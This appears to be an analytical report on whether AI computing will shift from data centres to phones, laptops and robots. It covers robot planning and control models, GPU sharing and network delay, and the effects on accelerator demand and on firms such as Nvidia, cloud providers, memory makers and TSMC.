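Learning from millions of users favours data centres. In Geyko and colleagues' tests, the task adapter, which was not trained on the user's own records, scored 46.8% at movie tagging without retrieving any records, while the original model scored 27.8% with retrieval, so other people's examples were more useful than the owner's. In Geng and colleagues' tests, central training did better than federated learning, and both did much better than training alone. Those tests gave every participant the same kind of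 general question, which favours pooling, and pooling would probably help less with truly personal habits. But nearly everybody wants AI that can reason, code and use apps, and a company that corrects a mistake centrally corrects it for all its users.

According to The Transcript Desk, Baker calls reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks whose results a computer can check, a "crude variant" of continual learning. It happens during central training, before the model is released. Phones could in principle share this work through federated learning, but they have done so only with very small models, and the fastest method in Geng and colleagues' tests moved most of the computing back to a server.

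Devices could gain most over data centres if each user has a different model. If every customer had a completely separate 8-billion-parameter model, a server would lose most of what it saves by batching, and a B200 could hold at most 48 of the models at 4 bits per parameter. A phone already serves only one person, so running a personal model takes no more computing power or memory than running a shared model of the same size.

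Adapters remove most of this advantage. A personal adapter takes only a few megabytes, so a server can run the shared model for everyone and apply each person's adapter separately. At rank 8 the adapters account for about 0.1% of the arithmetic. The device comes out ahead only if useful learning has to change a large part of the model, as test-time training does. That could happen, because Transformer reports that adapters work for small updates but can't handle larger changes of skill. But larger changes are also the hardest to fit in a phone's memory, and no phone experiment has yet gone much beyond small adapters on models of a few billion parameters.

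### What the laboratories report

Some people at the leading laboratories have been optimistic about continual learning. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to general intelligence. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought larger systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method.

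Google has published the best-known new designs. Its Titans architecture attaches a small memory module to a fixed model, and the module updates itself when it meets something surprising. Nested Learning, from November 2025, lets some of a model's layers change immediately while others stay stable. The test model, HOPE, had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that the method would be enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said it probably just made the model forget a little less. He wants a system that can gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it faces. Nobody has demonstrated one.

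Results that O'Neill and colleagues published in July 2026 suggest that Douglas was too optimistic, at least about the methods laboratories have made public. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that no frontier model learns by updating its parameters after release.

Nearly all this work runs on data-centre chips. O'Neill and colleagues used H100s and B200s, and the phone experiments come mainly from universities. The first commercial versions are also for companies rather than phone owners. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup to Build AI's Missing Feedback Loop* describes Trajectory, whose customers include the legal AI company Harvey. Trajectory updates its customers' models once a week and hopes eventually to update them every day.

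## Where a robot's computing is done

Robots look like the strongest case for on-device AI. Most requests to AI on a phone can wait a second or two, but a robot arm in mid-reach can't, and a mobile robot may also move out of range of its wireless network. Hailo's *The Revolution of Physical Intelligence Belongs at the Edge* gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a piece of paper just as a cat steps onto it. The robot has to change course at once, without waiting for a reply from a server. Hailo sells chips for devices, including the one Tummalapalli and colleagues attached to a Raspberry Pi, but the example is fair. Few of a robot's decisions are that urgent, though, and some leading laboratories already run most of a robot's AI in a data centre.

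### Planning and control

Many recent robots use a large, slow model for planning and a small, fast one for control. The planning model takes in the camera images and the instruction and produces a plan for what to do next, which the control model turns into motor commands.

Figure's *Helix* describes a planner and a controller that work together in the company's humanoid robots. The planner has 7 billion parameters and updates seven to nine times a second, or once every 110 to 140 milliseconds. The controller has only 80 million parameters and issues commands for the upper body 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds. It reads the planner's latest result from shared memory and uses it even if it is slightly out of date. Figure trained the two models with the same time lag they have in operation, so the controller learned to work from an old plan.

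Even over a good network, a round trip to a nearby server takes about 10 milliseconds, which is too long for the controller but acceptable for the planner. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), a study for SemiAnalysis, therefore treats planning as the natural part to move to a data centre. The controller keeps acting on the last plan while the next is on its way.

Robots can also tolerate more delay by requesting several movements at once. π0.7 is a 5-billion-parameter model from Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds models to control other firms' robots. Each run produces 50 steps of movement, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. Ai, Amin and colleagues explain in *π0.7* that the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before a new sequence, made from newer images, replaces the rest. They trained the model to tolerate delays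 of up to 240 milliseconds. On an Nvidia H100 it answers in 38 to 127 milliseconds, which leaves at least 110 milliseconds for the network.

This method doesn't protect the cat, because the robot may be acting on images half a second old. Chiam and colleagues accept that a robot needs its own safety controls, a timer that detects a lost connection, and a limit on how old a remote command may be.

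### What robot makers do now

Figure runs all of Helix on the robot, with each of its two models on its own low-power GPU. Figure says that perception, movement and reasoning also all run on board its Figure 03 robot.

Google offers both arrangements. Its Gemini Robotics model, announced in March 2025, ran mostly in Google's data centres, while a small part on the robot turned the results into movements. That June, Google announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs on a two-armed robot and needs no connection, though Google still considered the cloud version more capable. Sacra's *Local Inference as Structural Constraint* reports that Apptronik, an American robot maker, pairs its Apollo humanoid with the on-device model. Nvidia says a two-armed robot from Franka Robotics ran Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 model entirely on a Jetson Thor, the robot computer with 128 GB of memory. Jetson AI Lab's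 *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* explains how to run a quantized version of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on the same computer.

Physical Intelligence itself mostly runs its models off the robot. π0.7 runs on the same H100 as the model that breaks a task into steps. Quan Vuong, a co-founder, said in April 2026 that the company runs almost all its robot tests, including making coffee and folding laundry, from a data centre, according to Creative Reason's *The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026). Modal (2026), the cloud company that hosts some of this work, puts the added network delay at 10 to 15 milliseconds when the servers are in the same region as the robots. It also says that Physical Intelligence attaches GPUs to some of its robots. The cloud suits laboratory tests because engineers can try a larger model without refitting every machine. But in October 2026 the company also began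 a trial service that runs its models in the cloud for customers' own robots.

In some tasks, π0.7 needs more than one H100 because it also receives pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate 14-billion-parameter model generates them in 1.25 seconds on four more H100s, and refreshes them at least every four seconds while the robot keeps moving.

Nvidia's DreamZero needs even more computing for each movement. It has 14 billion parameters and generates a short video of what is about to happen together with the movements that would bring it about. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that DreamZero first took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement on one GPU. After changes that made it 38 times as fast, it produces new movements about seven times a second on two of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. The extra computing improves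 results. On familiar tasks in unfamiliar places, DreamZero got 62.2% of the way through on average, compared with 27.4% for the best rival trained on the same data. A 5-billion-parameter version managed 21% on simple tasks, compared with 50% for the full model.

Driverless cars carry their own computers because they have to react quickly and keep driving through tunnels and gaps in phone coverage. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves but can ask remote staff for advice. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. A car's battery often holds 75 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 2 for a humanoid robot's, so a car can power a chip that a humanoid couldn't.

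### Seven robots on one GPU

Chiam and colleagues expect robots that do one repetitive job to keep all their computing on board, because a small model is enough. They expect robots that do open-ended work to need large planning models, and would run those models in a data centre.

One reason to run a robot's computing on a remote GPU is to save battery power. A humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, and the robot uses a few hundred watts in normal motion. A single Blackwell GPU draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, it would take over an hour to drain the battery, not minutes as they write, but it needs liquid cooling that no humanoid could carry. An onboard Jetson Thor draws 40 to 130 watts. A robot that uses a remote GPU instead needs a radio and a processor for its cameras, which together draw 20 to 30 watts. For a humanoid that uses 300 watts to move,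 computing on the Thor would shorten a battery life of about six hours by at most about an hour and a half.

Where the computing is done matters more for a light robot. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, looked at Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm that uses only 30 watts for its motors and sensors. With its computing done elsewhere, it would run for about six hours on a charge, up to 160% longer than with a powerful computer on board.

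The other reason is calculation speed. Robot models handle a small, steady stream of images and movements, so memory bandwidth limits them less than it limits chatbots. They depend more on how many calculations a chip can do per second, and a Thor can do about a fourteenth as many as a B300, a newer version of the B200. When Pohland and colleagues ran DreamZero on a Thor without all of Nvidia's improvements, it took 19 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement.

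Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero on one B300 GPU to serve several robots in turn. They didn't use batching, because one robot's request already kept the chip's arithmetic units busy. Each answer gave a robot its next 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would stall if the next answer took longer than that. The GPU could serve at most seven robots. With seven, 99% of the answers arrived within 1.16 seconds and none came too late. A server with eight B300s could therefore serve 56 robots.

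They then compared this with giving each robot its own Thor. Sharing a GPU uses less of the most advanced silicon per robot once more than about seven robots share it, and less memory once more than about five do. The B300 could serve about seven, so sharing saved no advanced silicon in this test. It saved a little under a third of the memory, and perhaps less, because by Micron's ratio of three to one, the 288 GB of HBM on a B300 take up as much silicon as the memory of nearly seven Thors.

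Sharing doesn't look cheaper to buy either. At $3,499 each, the price of a developer kit, 56 Thors cost $196,000. Eight Blackwell chips cost $240,000 to $320,000 at the prices Huang gave in 2024, not counting the rest of the server. For the extra money, the buyer can use a model that a Thor can't run fast enough. Even with all of Nvidia's improvements, a chip with a fourteenth of the B300's computing power would need about two seconds to compute each 1.6 seconds of movement.

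Chiam and colleagues don't expect robots to strain the supply of wafers soon. A million robot chips of 400 square millimetres would take only about ten thousand wafers. They think supply would tighten only if robots needed tens of millions of chips a year, well beyond 2030. Nvidia has little reason to hurry to make more robot chips, because its profit margin is lower on its Jetson robot computers than on data-centre GPUs, and the Jetson Thor now uses the same TSMC manufacturing process as Blackwell GPUs.

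### How the result changes

DreamZero builds each answer by refining random noise, usually in four steps. Chiam and colleagues used one step to save time, but didn't test how well the robots then did their jobs. When Ye and colleagues cut the steps to one, the robot's progress at clearing a table fell from 83% to 52%. Retraining the model for a single step raised it to 74%, but Chiam and colleagues hadn't used the retrained version. Four steps take 350 milliseconds, compared with 150 for one, so at full quality a B300 could serve about three robots. Each robot would then use more silicon and memory in the data centre than it would with a Thor on board.

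The 1.6-second limit is also generous. It keeps a robot from running out of movements, but a robot that waits more than a second for an answer will be slow to react when a person steps in front of it. Ye and colleagues aimed for less than 200 milliseconds and gave one robot a new set of movements about seven times a second. At that rate, a B300 could serve only one robot.

Smaller models improve the figures. Yotta Labs (2026) measured π0.5 at 35.9 milliseconds per answer on a B300.

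| Model on one B300 | Each robot needs an answer every | Time per answer | Robots served |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero, one step | 1.6 s | About 0.15 s | 7 (measured) |
| DreamZero, four steps | 1.6 s | 0.35 s | About 3 |
| DreamZero, one step | 0.15 s | About 0.15 s | 1 |
| π0.5 | 0.5 s | 0.036 s | About 9 |

The estimates for four steps and for π0.5 assume that the GPU is busy two-thirds of the time, as it was in the SemiAnalysis test. Batching, or processing several robots' requests together, could raise the π0.5 estimate. Chiam and colleagues expect it to raise the output of such models almost in proportion to the number of robots, but Pohland and colleagues measured a smaller gain. On an older A100, one π0.5 request took 63 milliseconds and four together took 158, so batching raised output only 1.6 times. That gain would still raise the estimate to about 15 robots.

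But a robot that needs only π0.5 can work without a data centre. Pohland and colleagues had a pair of small robot arms pass a roll of tape between them and put it in a box, 20 times with each computer. The arms succeeded 80% of the time with either an A100 or a Thor. With an older Jetson Orin they succeeded 30% of the time, because each answer took 440 milliseconds and the arms kept running out of movements and jerking. A mobile robot's mapping, planning, navigation and object handling also took about 50 GB of memory together, too much for an Orin with 32 GB.

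Chiam and colleagues also assumed a network delay of 10 milliseconds, with the GPU on the same site as the robots. Even a delay of 100 milliseconds would hardly affect DreamZero, because it is a small part of 1.6 seconds. Delay matters more to models that answer often. When Pohland and colleagues added a delay that averaged 10 milliseconds each way and varied a good deal, the success rate on the tape task fell from 80% to 70% with a desktop Nvidia computer. A faster GPU brought it back to 80%. The drop was only two attempts in 20, so this is weak evidence that network delay lowers the success rate.

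The video results are more worrying for a large fleet. One robot's three camera feeds, compressed without loss of detail, took about 100 megabits a second, so 56 robots would send 5.6 gigabits a second, more than most factory wireless networks could carry reliably. Heavier compression, which discards some detail, cut this to 12 megabits or less per robot, but the arms then succeeded less often. Other robots' traffic also slowed the network. On a busy Wi-Fi network, the average round trip rose to nearly 25 milliseconds, with much longer delays at times.

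A factory can pay for a good network and put a server in the next room. A home robot would depend on its owner's broadband, and would have to stop or switch to a simpler model whenever the connection failed for more than a second or two. Farm machines, mining robots and most drones need all their essential computing on board.

### What robots would add to data-centre demand

The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. Many of them did little that needed a large planning model. SemiAnalysis reports that people don't see the humanoids of Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, as useful beyond entertainment and research. If all 13,000 robots had run DreamZero, with seven robots sharing each GPU, they would have needed about 1,900 GPUs, worth $56–74 million. Nvidia's data-centre business now brings in that much revenue about every hour and a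 half.

Factories buy far more robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, but most of these repeat movements that engineers have programmed and don't need such a model. If all of them used one, with seven robots sharing each GPU, they would need 77,000 GPUs, less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales at their current rate. Adding a tenth to those sales would take more than 8 million new robots a year sharing GPUs in this way, or about 1.2 million if each needed a whole GPU, as DreamZero does at full speed. Few customers could afford a whole GPU for each robot, because at the $6.98 an hour that Patil paid, an H100 that runs around the clock costs about $61,000 a year, more than twice the price of the Unitree robot.

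Robots that compute on board would take little work from data centres, because almost none of their computing happens there today. They would compete for memory instead. A million Thors hold as much LPDDR memory as nearly 11 million phones with 12 GB each, or about 1% of a year's phones.

On-board computing can add to data-centre demand, as it has with cars. Tesla delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025, each with its own computer for assisted driving, so cars already outnumber humanoids by more than a hundred to one. In mid-2025 Tesla had the equivalent of 67,000 H100 chips at its Texas factory to train the driving software. Robots that learn from experience would need similar training. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.7 model partly on recordings of its robots' earlier attempts, including failed ones.

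## What a shift would do to demand for data-centre accelerators

Robots and cars add little to accelerator sales this decade, so the effect of on-device AI on chip sales depends on how much work phones and laptops take from data centres and, more importantly, on how fast the remaining work grows.

### What the accelerators do now

AI companies use accelerators for training, for research (test runs, failed ideas, making practice material for models) and for inference. No company publishes the full split. Deloitte forecasts that inference will account for about two-thirds of this use in 2026, leaving about a third for training and research. Inference's share can be much lower at a leading laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion went on answering users.

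OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10–15%. Smaller laboratories, companies that run open-weight models, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, probably account for much of the rest. Outside estimates put recommenders at about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. Recommenders rank huge numbers of items using what other people have just clicked on, so a phone couldn't take over this work.

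Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, say that long agent jobs now dominate inference traffic on commercial servers, and that OpenAI's enterprise spending on agents overtook ChatGPT spending in April 2026. The laboratories also use agents heavily themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside developers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn. This is inference done for research, so the two are getting harder to separate. None of this work is likely to move to laptops, because laboratories guard their best models closely.

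### Why a share of requests is not a share of computing

Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla worked out how much computing different requests need in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). They imagined all 3.4 million of Nvidia's main Blackwell server chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, running Kimi K2.6. This is an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Every request gets a 1,000-token answer, and only the length of the input varies.

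| Tokens read per request | Typical use | Tokens all the chips could write per second | Computing per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General use | 20 billion | 1 |
| 25,000 | Average step by a coding agent | 6 billion | About 3 |
| 128,000 | Long agent session | 500 million | 40 |

Long requests cost more because users can share only part of the work. To write a 1,000-token answer, a rack of 72 chips spends about 870 milliseconds reading the model's parameters, and everyone in the batch shares that time. Each user also needs about 1.5 milliseconds of unshared arithmetic. With 8,000 tokens to read, adding users lowers the cost per token until the batch reaches about 870, when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading from memory. With 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130 users. Emberson and Sevilla then adjusted these ideal figures to match 111 real tests, in which the chips reached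 about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth.

By one estimate, if one request in 40 came from a long agent session, it would use as much computing as the other 39 together. Devices could then answer those 39 and take over only half the computing from data centres.

The factor of 40 is probably too high for a single agent step, because Emberson and Sevilla treated every request as new. Successive steps of an agent's job share most of their input, and a server that keeps the KV cache doesn't have to process the shared part again. In the agent workloads that Quilici and colleagues collected, more than 95% of the input could come from the cache. But an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one job.

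### One hundred units of computing

Suppose the world's data centres do 100 units of AI computing today, of which 40 go to training and research, 15 to chat, and 45 to agents and long reasoning. This split is an assumption that nobody has measured, though it roughly fits Deloitte's prediction and gives agents most of the inference. It also leaves out recommender systems, and including them would reduce the share that devices could take.

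Say devices take 70% of chat, about the success rate of the best single laptop model in the Stanford study. Data centres lose 10.5 units and keep 89.5. If demand for the remaining work grows 2.5 times a year, the time it takes to fill the same chips again is:

years = ln(100 ÷ 89.5) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.12

That is about six weeks. If devices took half of all inference, which would require them to do all the chat and a third of the agent work, data centres would lose 30 units, and growth would replace them in 4.7 months. Even if devices took all inference, the 40 units left in data centres would grow by a factor of 2.5 in a year, back to 100.

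*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs that growth has slowed further, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Sales and the stock of chips can grow at different rates. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the stock grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022, because the 2023 surge started from a small base. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate too. It seems to be nearly there, since Epoch AI's latest figure for the stock's annual growth is 2.6 times.

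### Sales depend on growth

For those six weeks, nobody needs to buy a chip. At the current rate, Nvidia's data-centre sales come to about $50 billion over six weeks and nearly $170 billion over 4.7 months.

Companies buy accelerators mainly to add capacity. If data centres have 100 units now and will need 250 in a year, they buy 150. If they will need only 200, they buy 100. Purchases are then a third lower than in the first case, even though demand for computing still doubles. Economists call this the accelerator principle, a term unrelated to the chips.

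In most industries, customers replace worn-out equipment even when they aren't expanding, which supports sales. Accelerator makers have almost no such support. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the chips that data centres bought six years ago, now due for replacement, make up less than one of the 100 units.

The table shows what would happen to purchases over the next year. Without a shift to devices, all three kinds of work grow 2.5 times. The stock was 40 units a year ago, so data centres bought 60 units last year. The last column assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing than the year before, the historical rate according to Epoch AI.

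| Over the next year | Capacity needed | Units bought | Compared with no shift | Spending compared with last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift to devices | 250 | 150 | | +92% |
| Devices take 70% of chat | 224 | 124 | −18% | +59% |
| Devices take half of inference, spread over three years | 222 | 122 | −19% | +56% |
| Demand only doubles | 200 | 100 | −33% | +28% |
| Devices take half of inference within the year | 175 | 75 | −50% | −4% |

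Spending would fall only if half of all inference moved to devices within a year, which no phone or laptop on sale could support. To slow annual growth from 2.5 times to a doubling, devices would have to take over a fifth of data-centre work in one year, which is more than all of chat. To keep growth that low the next year, they would have to take another fifth of what was left.

But suppliers have prepared for fast growth, so a smaller rise in demand could still hurt them. Nvidia spent about $29 billion making what it sold last quarter, based on the 74.8% gross margin reported by secwatch.observer. Its $390 billion of commitments to suppliers would cover more than three years of production at that rate, or less than two if sales keep doubling each year. If customers spend 28% more than last year, as in the table's fourth row, Nvidia would probably still have ordered too much.

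Growth in demand may also slow for reasons unrelated to devices. In May, Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing faster than the rest of the industry, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can no longer increase that share, sustaining their fourfold annual growth would require investment to more than double each year, which Epoch AI thinks could happen only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

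If demand grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, data centres would need 14 weeks to replace the chat workloads lost to devices and almost 11 months to replace the loss of half of all inference. A shift to devices would therefore hurt accelerator demand most if it came when investment was already slowing.

### Demand for tokens against supply

Emberson and Sevilla also tried to estimate whether demand is outgrowing what chips can supply. They expect the number of tokens the world can produce, for a model of fixed size, to grow 3.4-fold a year. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View have been growing about tenfold a year.

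One estimate of absolute demand assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. That gives between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could easily meet even the higher figure if requests were short, but only an eighth of it with long agent sessions.

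The tenfold growth rate is the least reliable of these numbers. It counts input and output tokens together, and some of the growth comes from small models that need less computing per token, so demand for computing is growing more slowly than the number of tokens. Small-model tokens are also the easiest to move to devices. If the rate were right, though, devices would have to handle about two-thirds of all tokens within a year just to slow the growth of demand to that of supply.

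Newer chips are helping supply to catch up. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Li found that capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6 times while computing power grew 2.6 times. Data centres therefore need fewer chips for a given amount of agent work. This is good for buyers but could slow chip sales, as could a shift to devices.

As long as chips are scarce, work that moves to devices may not reduce sales. The example of 100 units assumes that companies buy exactly what they need. In a shortage, they buy everything the factories can make, and any capacity that chat users free up goes to other customers. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, say that the supply of HBM limits production of AI hardware. A shortage could even cause a shift to devices. Emberson and Sevilla expect a crunch to raise the price of the largest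 models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. They don't discuss phones, but a small model could run on one.

Even if phones never improve, the chip shortage would end if companies ran out of useful work for agents. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Those agents could easily work more hours than all of America's knowledge workers combined.

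### Cheaper AI and the DeepSeek shock

Some investors think cheaper AI will always lead to more use of data centres. They often cite William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam.

The effect depends on price elasticity, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Suppose a task comes to need a tenth as much computing, and its price also falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of 1.5, people do about 32 times as many tasks and use 3.2 times as much computing in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, they do 3.2 times as many tasks and use only a third as much computing. With an elasticity of 1, total computing stays the same.

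January 2025 looked like a test of whether cheaper AI would reduce demand for accelerators. DeepSeek's new reasoning model came close to OpenAI's best, and the company had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote on social media that this was the Jevons paradox again, meaning that greater efficiency would increase the use of AI.

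Chip orders did not fall after the shock. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion in the four quarters that ended in January 2025 and $131.4 billion in the next three, according to Epoch AI's figures. By the autumn it was $51.2 billion a quarter, 66% more than a year earlier, and Huang described cloud GPUs as "sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia's total revenue for the year after the shock was $215.9 billion, up 65%.

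The investors who sold in January 2025 were therefore wrong about chip sales, at least for the next two years. But cheaper models didn't necessarily cause the rise. The largest customers had already planned much of their spending for 2025. Reasoning models and coding agents arrived in the same period and used far more tokens for each task, so demand would probably have grown strongly without DeepSeek. Data-centre revenue also grew more slowly at first than in the year before the shock, when it rose 143%. The long-run evidence that cheaper AI increases total spending is a little better. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, yet total spending has kept rising. That fits an elasticity above 1, but customers are also paying for abilities that no model had before.

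The bigger problem with using Jevons here is that a phone running its own model doesn't use data-centre chips. DeepSeek made tokens from those chips cheaper, so people who used more tokens needed more of the chips. Cheaper tokens from phones are more like a better engine that doesn't burn coal. Total use of AI could grow enormously without any benefit to the owners of data centres.

They would still benefit if the local model sent extra work to the large one, as Amon's always-on phone assistant might. Nobody has yet measured how many data-centre requests an on-device model creates and how many it replaces.

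### Who would gain and who would lose

| Business | Most inference moves to devices | Both grow | Data centres keep nearly all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data centres | Sales fall well short of plans | Slightly slower growth | Fast growth, but more rivals |
| Nvidia, Edge Computing | Gains from a small base | Gains | Little change |
| Large cloud companies | Spare servers, lower rents | Lose cheap requests | Gain if customers keep paying |
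| Lenders to AI clouds | Losses on some loans | Depends on rents | Mostly safe |
| Phone and PC chip makers | Gain most | Gain | Suffer from expensive memory |
| Memory makers | Gain if buyers accept the price | Gain | Gain |
| TSMC | Could go either way | Gains | Gains |

Nvidia's data-centre sales are growing fastest outside its hyperscale customers. Sales to AI clouds, industry and other companies were $47.5 billion last quarter, up 195% in a year, which implies that hyperscale sales grew by about 71%. The faster-growing group includes specialist AI clouds, which rent out accelerators and often borrow to buy them. If rental prices fell, these firms would probably cut their orders sooner than Google or Microsoft.

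Nvidia's Edge Computing business covers PC chips, desktop machines for running agents, robot computers, a platform for driverless cars, and software that makes open models run faster on Nvidia's own PC hardware (Nvidia, 2026). If data-centre revenue fell 10%, Edge Computing would have to grow to 2.3 times its current size to make up the difference. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, which would give it a position in local AI beyond selling chips (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026).

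Nvidia may lose market share even if nearly all AI work stays in data centres. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Thompson's argument about agents also points to cheaper chips. Stratechery explains that a GPU leaves its expensive memory underused while it reads a prompt, and its arithmetic units underused while it writes the answer, so companies that run agents overnight may not want to pay for both.

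**Cloud companies** carry most of the risk because they own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they can put spare chips to other uses. Stratechery points out that the GPUs Anthropic rents from SpaceX originally trained xAI's models, and chips that run models could likewise be switched to training. If chat left the data centres, AI laboratories would probably use some of the freed chips for research, but they would expect to pay less for them.

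**Lenders** have become more important as the build-out has outgrown the companies' own cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a June 2026 projection that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Nvidia has announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and three other investment firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. Lenders whose loans depend on rental income need rents to hold up for years. Older chips are the most exposed to a shift to devices, because they run small models well and phones and laptops can run small models too.

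Phone and PC chip makers such as Qualcomm, Apple, AMD and Intel would gain most from a shift, but the sums are small compared with data-centre sales. If a billion phones a year each carried an extra $50 of AI hardware, the total would be $50 billion, which Nvidia's data-centre business takes in in about six weeks. Buyers would also have to accept the higher price, when expensive memory has already cut phone sales.

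Memory makers are in the best position. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can move production between HBM and LPDDR, though not quickly. Because personal chips need far more memory per user than shared ones, a large shift of AI to devices could raise total demand for memory even if HBM sales fell. The risk is that phone buyers settle for smaller models instead of paying for more memory.

**TSMC**, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, supplies both data centres and devices. People buy phones anyway, so it would gain only from the extra silicon AI adds to each one. If a billion phones a year each had 20 square millimetres more, they would use as much silicon as about 12 million Blackwell accelerators, at roughly 1,600 square millimetres each. Nvidia's current annual data-centre revenue is equivalent to sales of about the same number of accelerators at $35,000 each. TSMC also earns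 money from packaging accelerators together with their HBM, and phones wouldn't replace that income.

### Signs that devices are taking over

A fall in Nvidia's sales would not prove that work was moving to devices, because customers might have switched to TPUs, run short of money or found that agents weren't worth the cost. To conclude that it was, investors would need to see several things change together.

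| What to watch | Latest reading | What would suggest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | Growing 2.5 times a year | Growth below 2 times for several quarters while people use AI more |
| Rent for an accelerator | Up about 30% in early 2026 | A lasting fall, starting with older chips |
| Small models rented in the cloud | No regular public total | Fewer tokens from small models, while large models keep growing |
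| Nvidia's growth over a year | 42% in Edge Computing, 110% in data centres | Edge Computing grows faster for a year or more |
| Memory in phones | 12 GB on phones that run Apple's largest local model | 24 GB or more on mid-priced phones |
| AI companies' subscriptions | No plan ran partly on the customer's PC when Mainelli wrote in 2026 | A leading laboratory offers one |
| Apple's daily limits on server features | In force | Apple moves those features onto the phone |

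Use of small models in the cloud is the most informative of these, because a phone or laptop could answer those requests. If it fell while use of large models grew, a recession or a switch to TPUs probably wouldn't explain the change. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter already publish prices and usage for each model, but they handle only a small part of the world's requests. A measure of small-model use would also have to cover models of the same ability over time, since companies keep replacing older small models with newer ones.

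A shift would probably affect accelerator rents before chip sales. Cloud companies order chips many months ahead, so Nvidia's revenue partly reflects what they expected last year, whereas a company with idle accelerators can cut the rent it charges the same day. In May, Epoch AI attributed the rise in rents mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fall could also mean that one of them had stopped expanding. Phone memory sizes would change more slowly but would give several years' warning.

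Some apparent evidence for local AI is weak. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that research papers mention. Mentions of Apple's chips rose from 741 to 998 in a year, and the index suggests that local inference is a likely reason. But a paper that used one MacBook counts as much as one that used a thousand servers, and mentions of AMD's chips rose faster, from 251 to 472.

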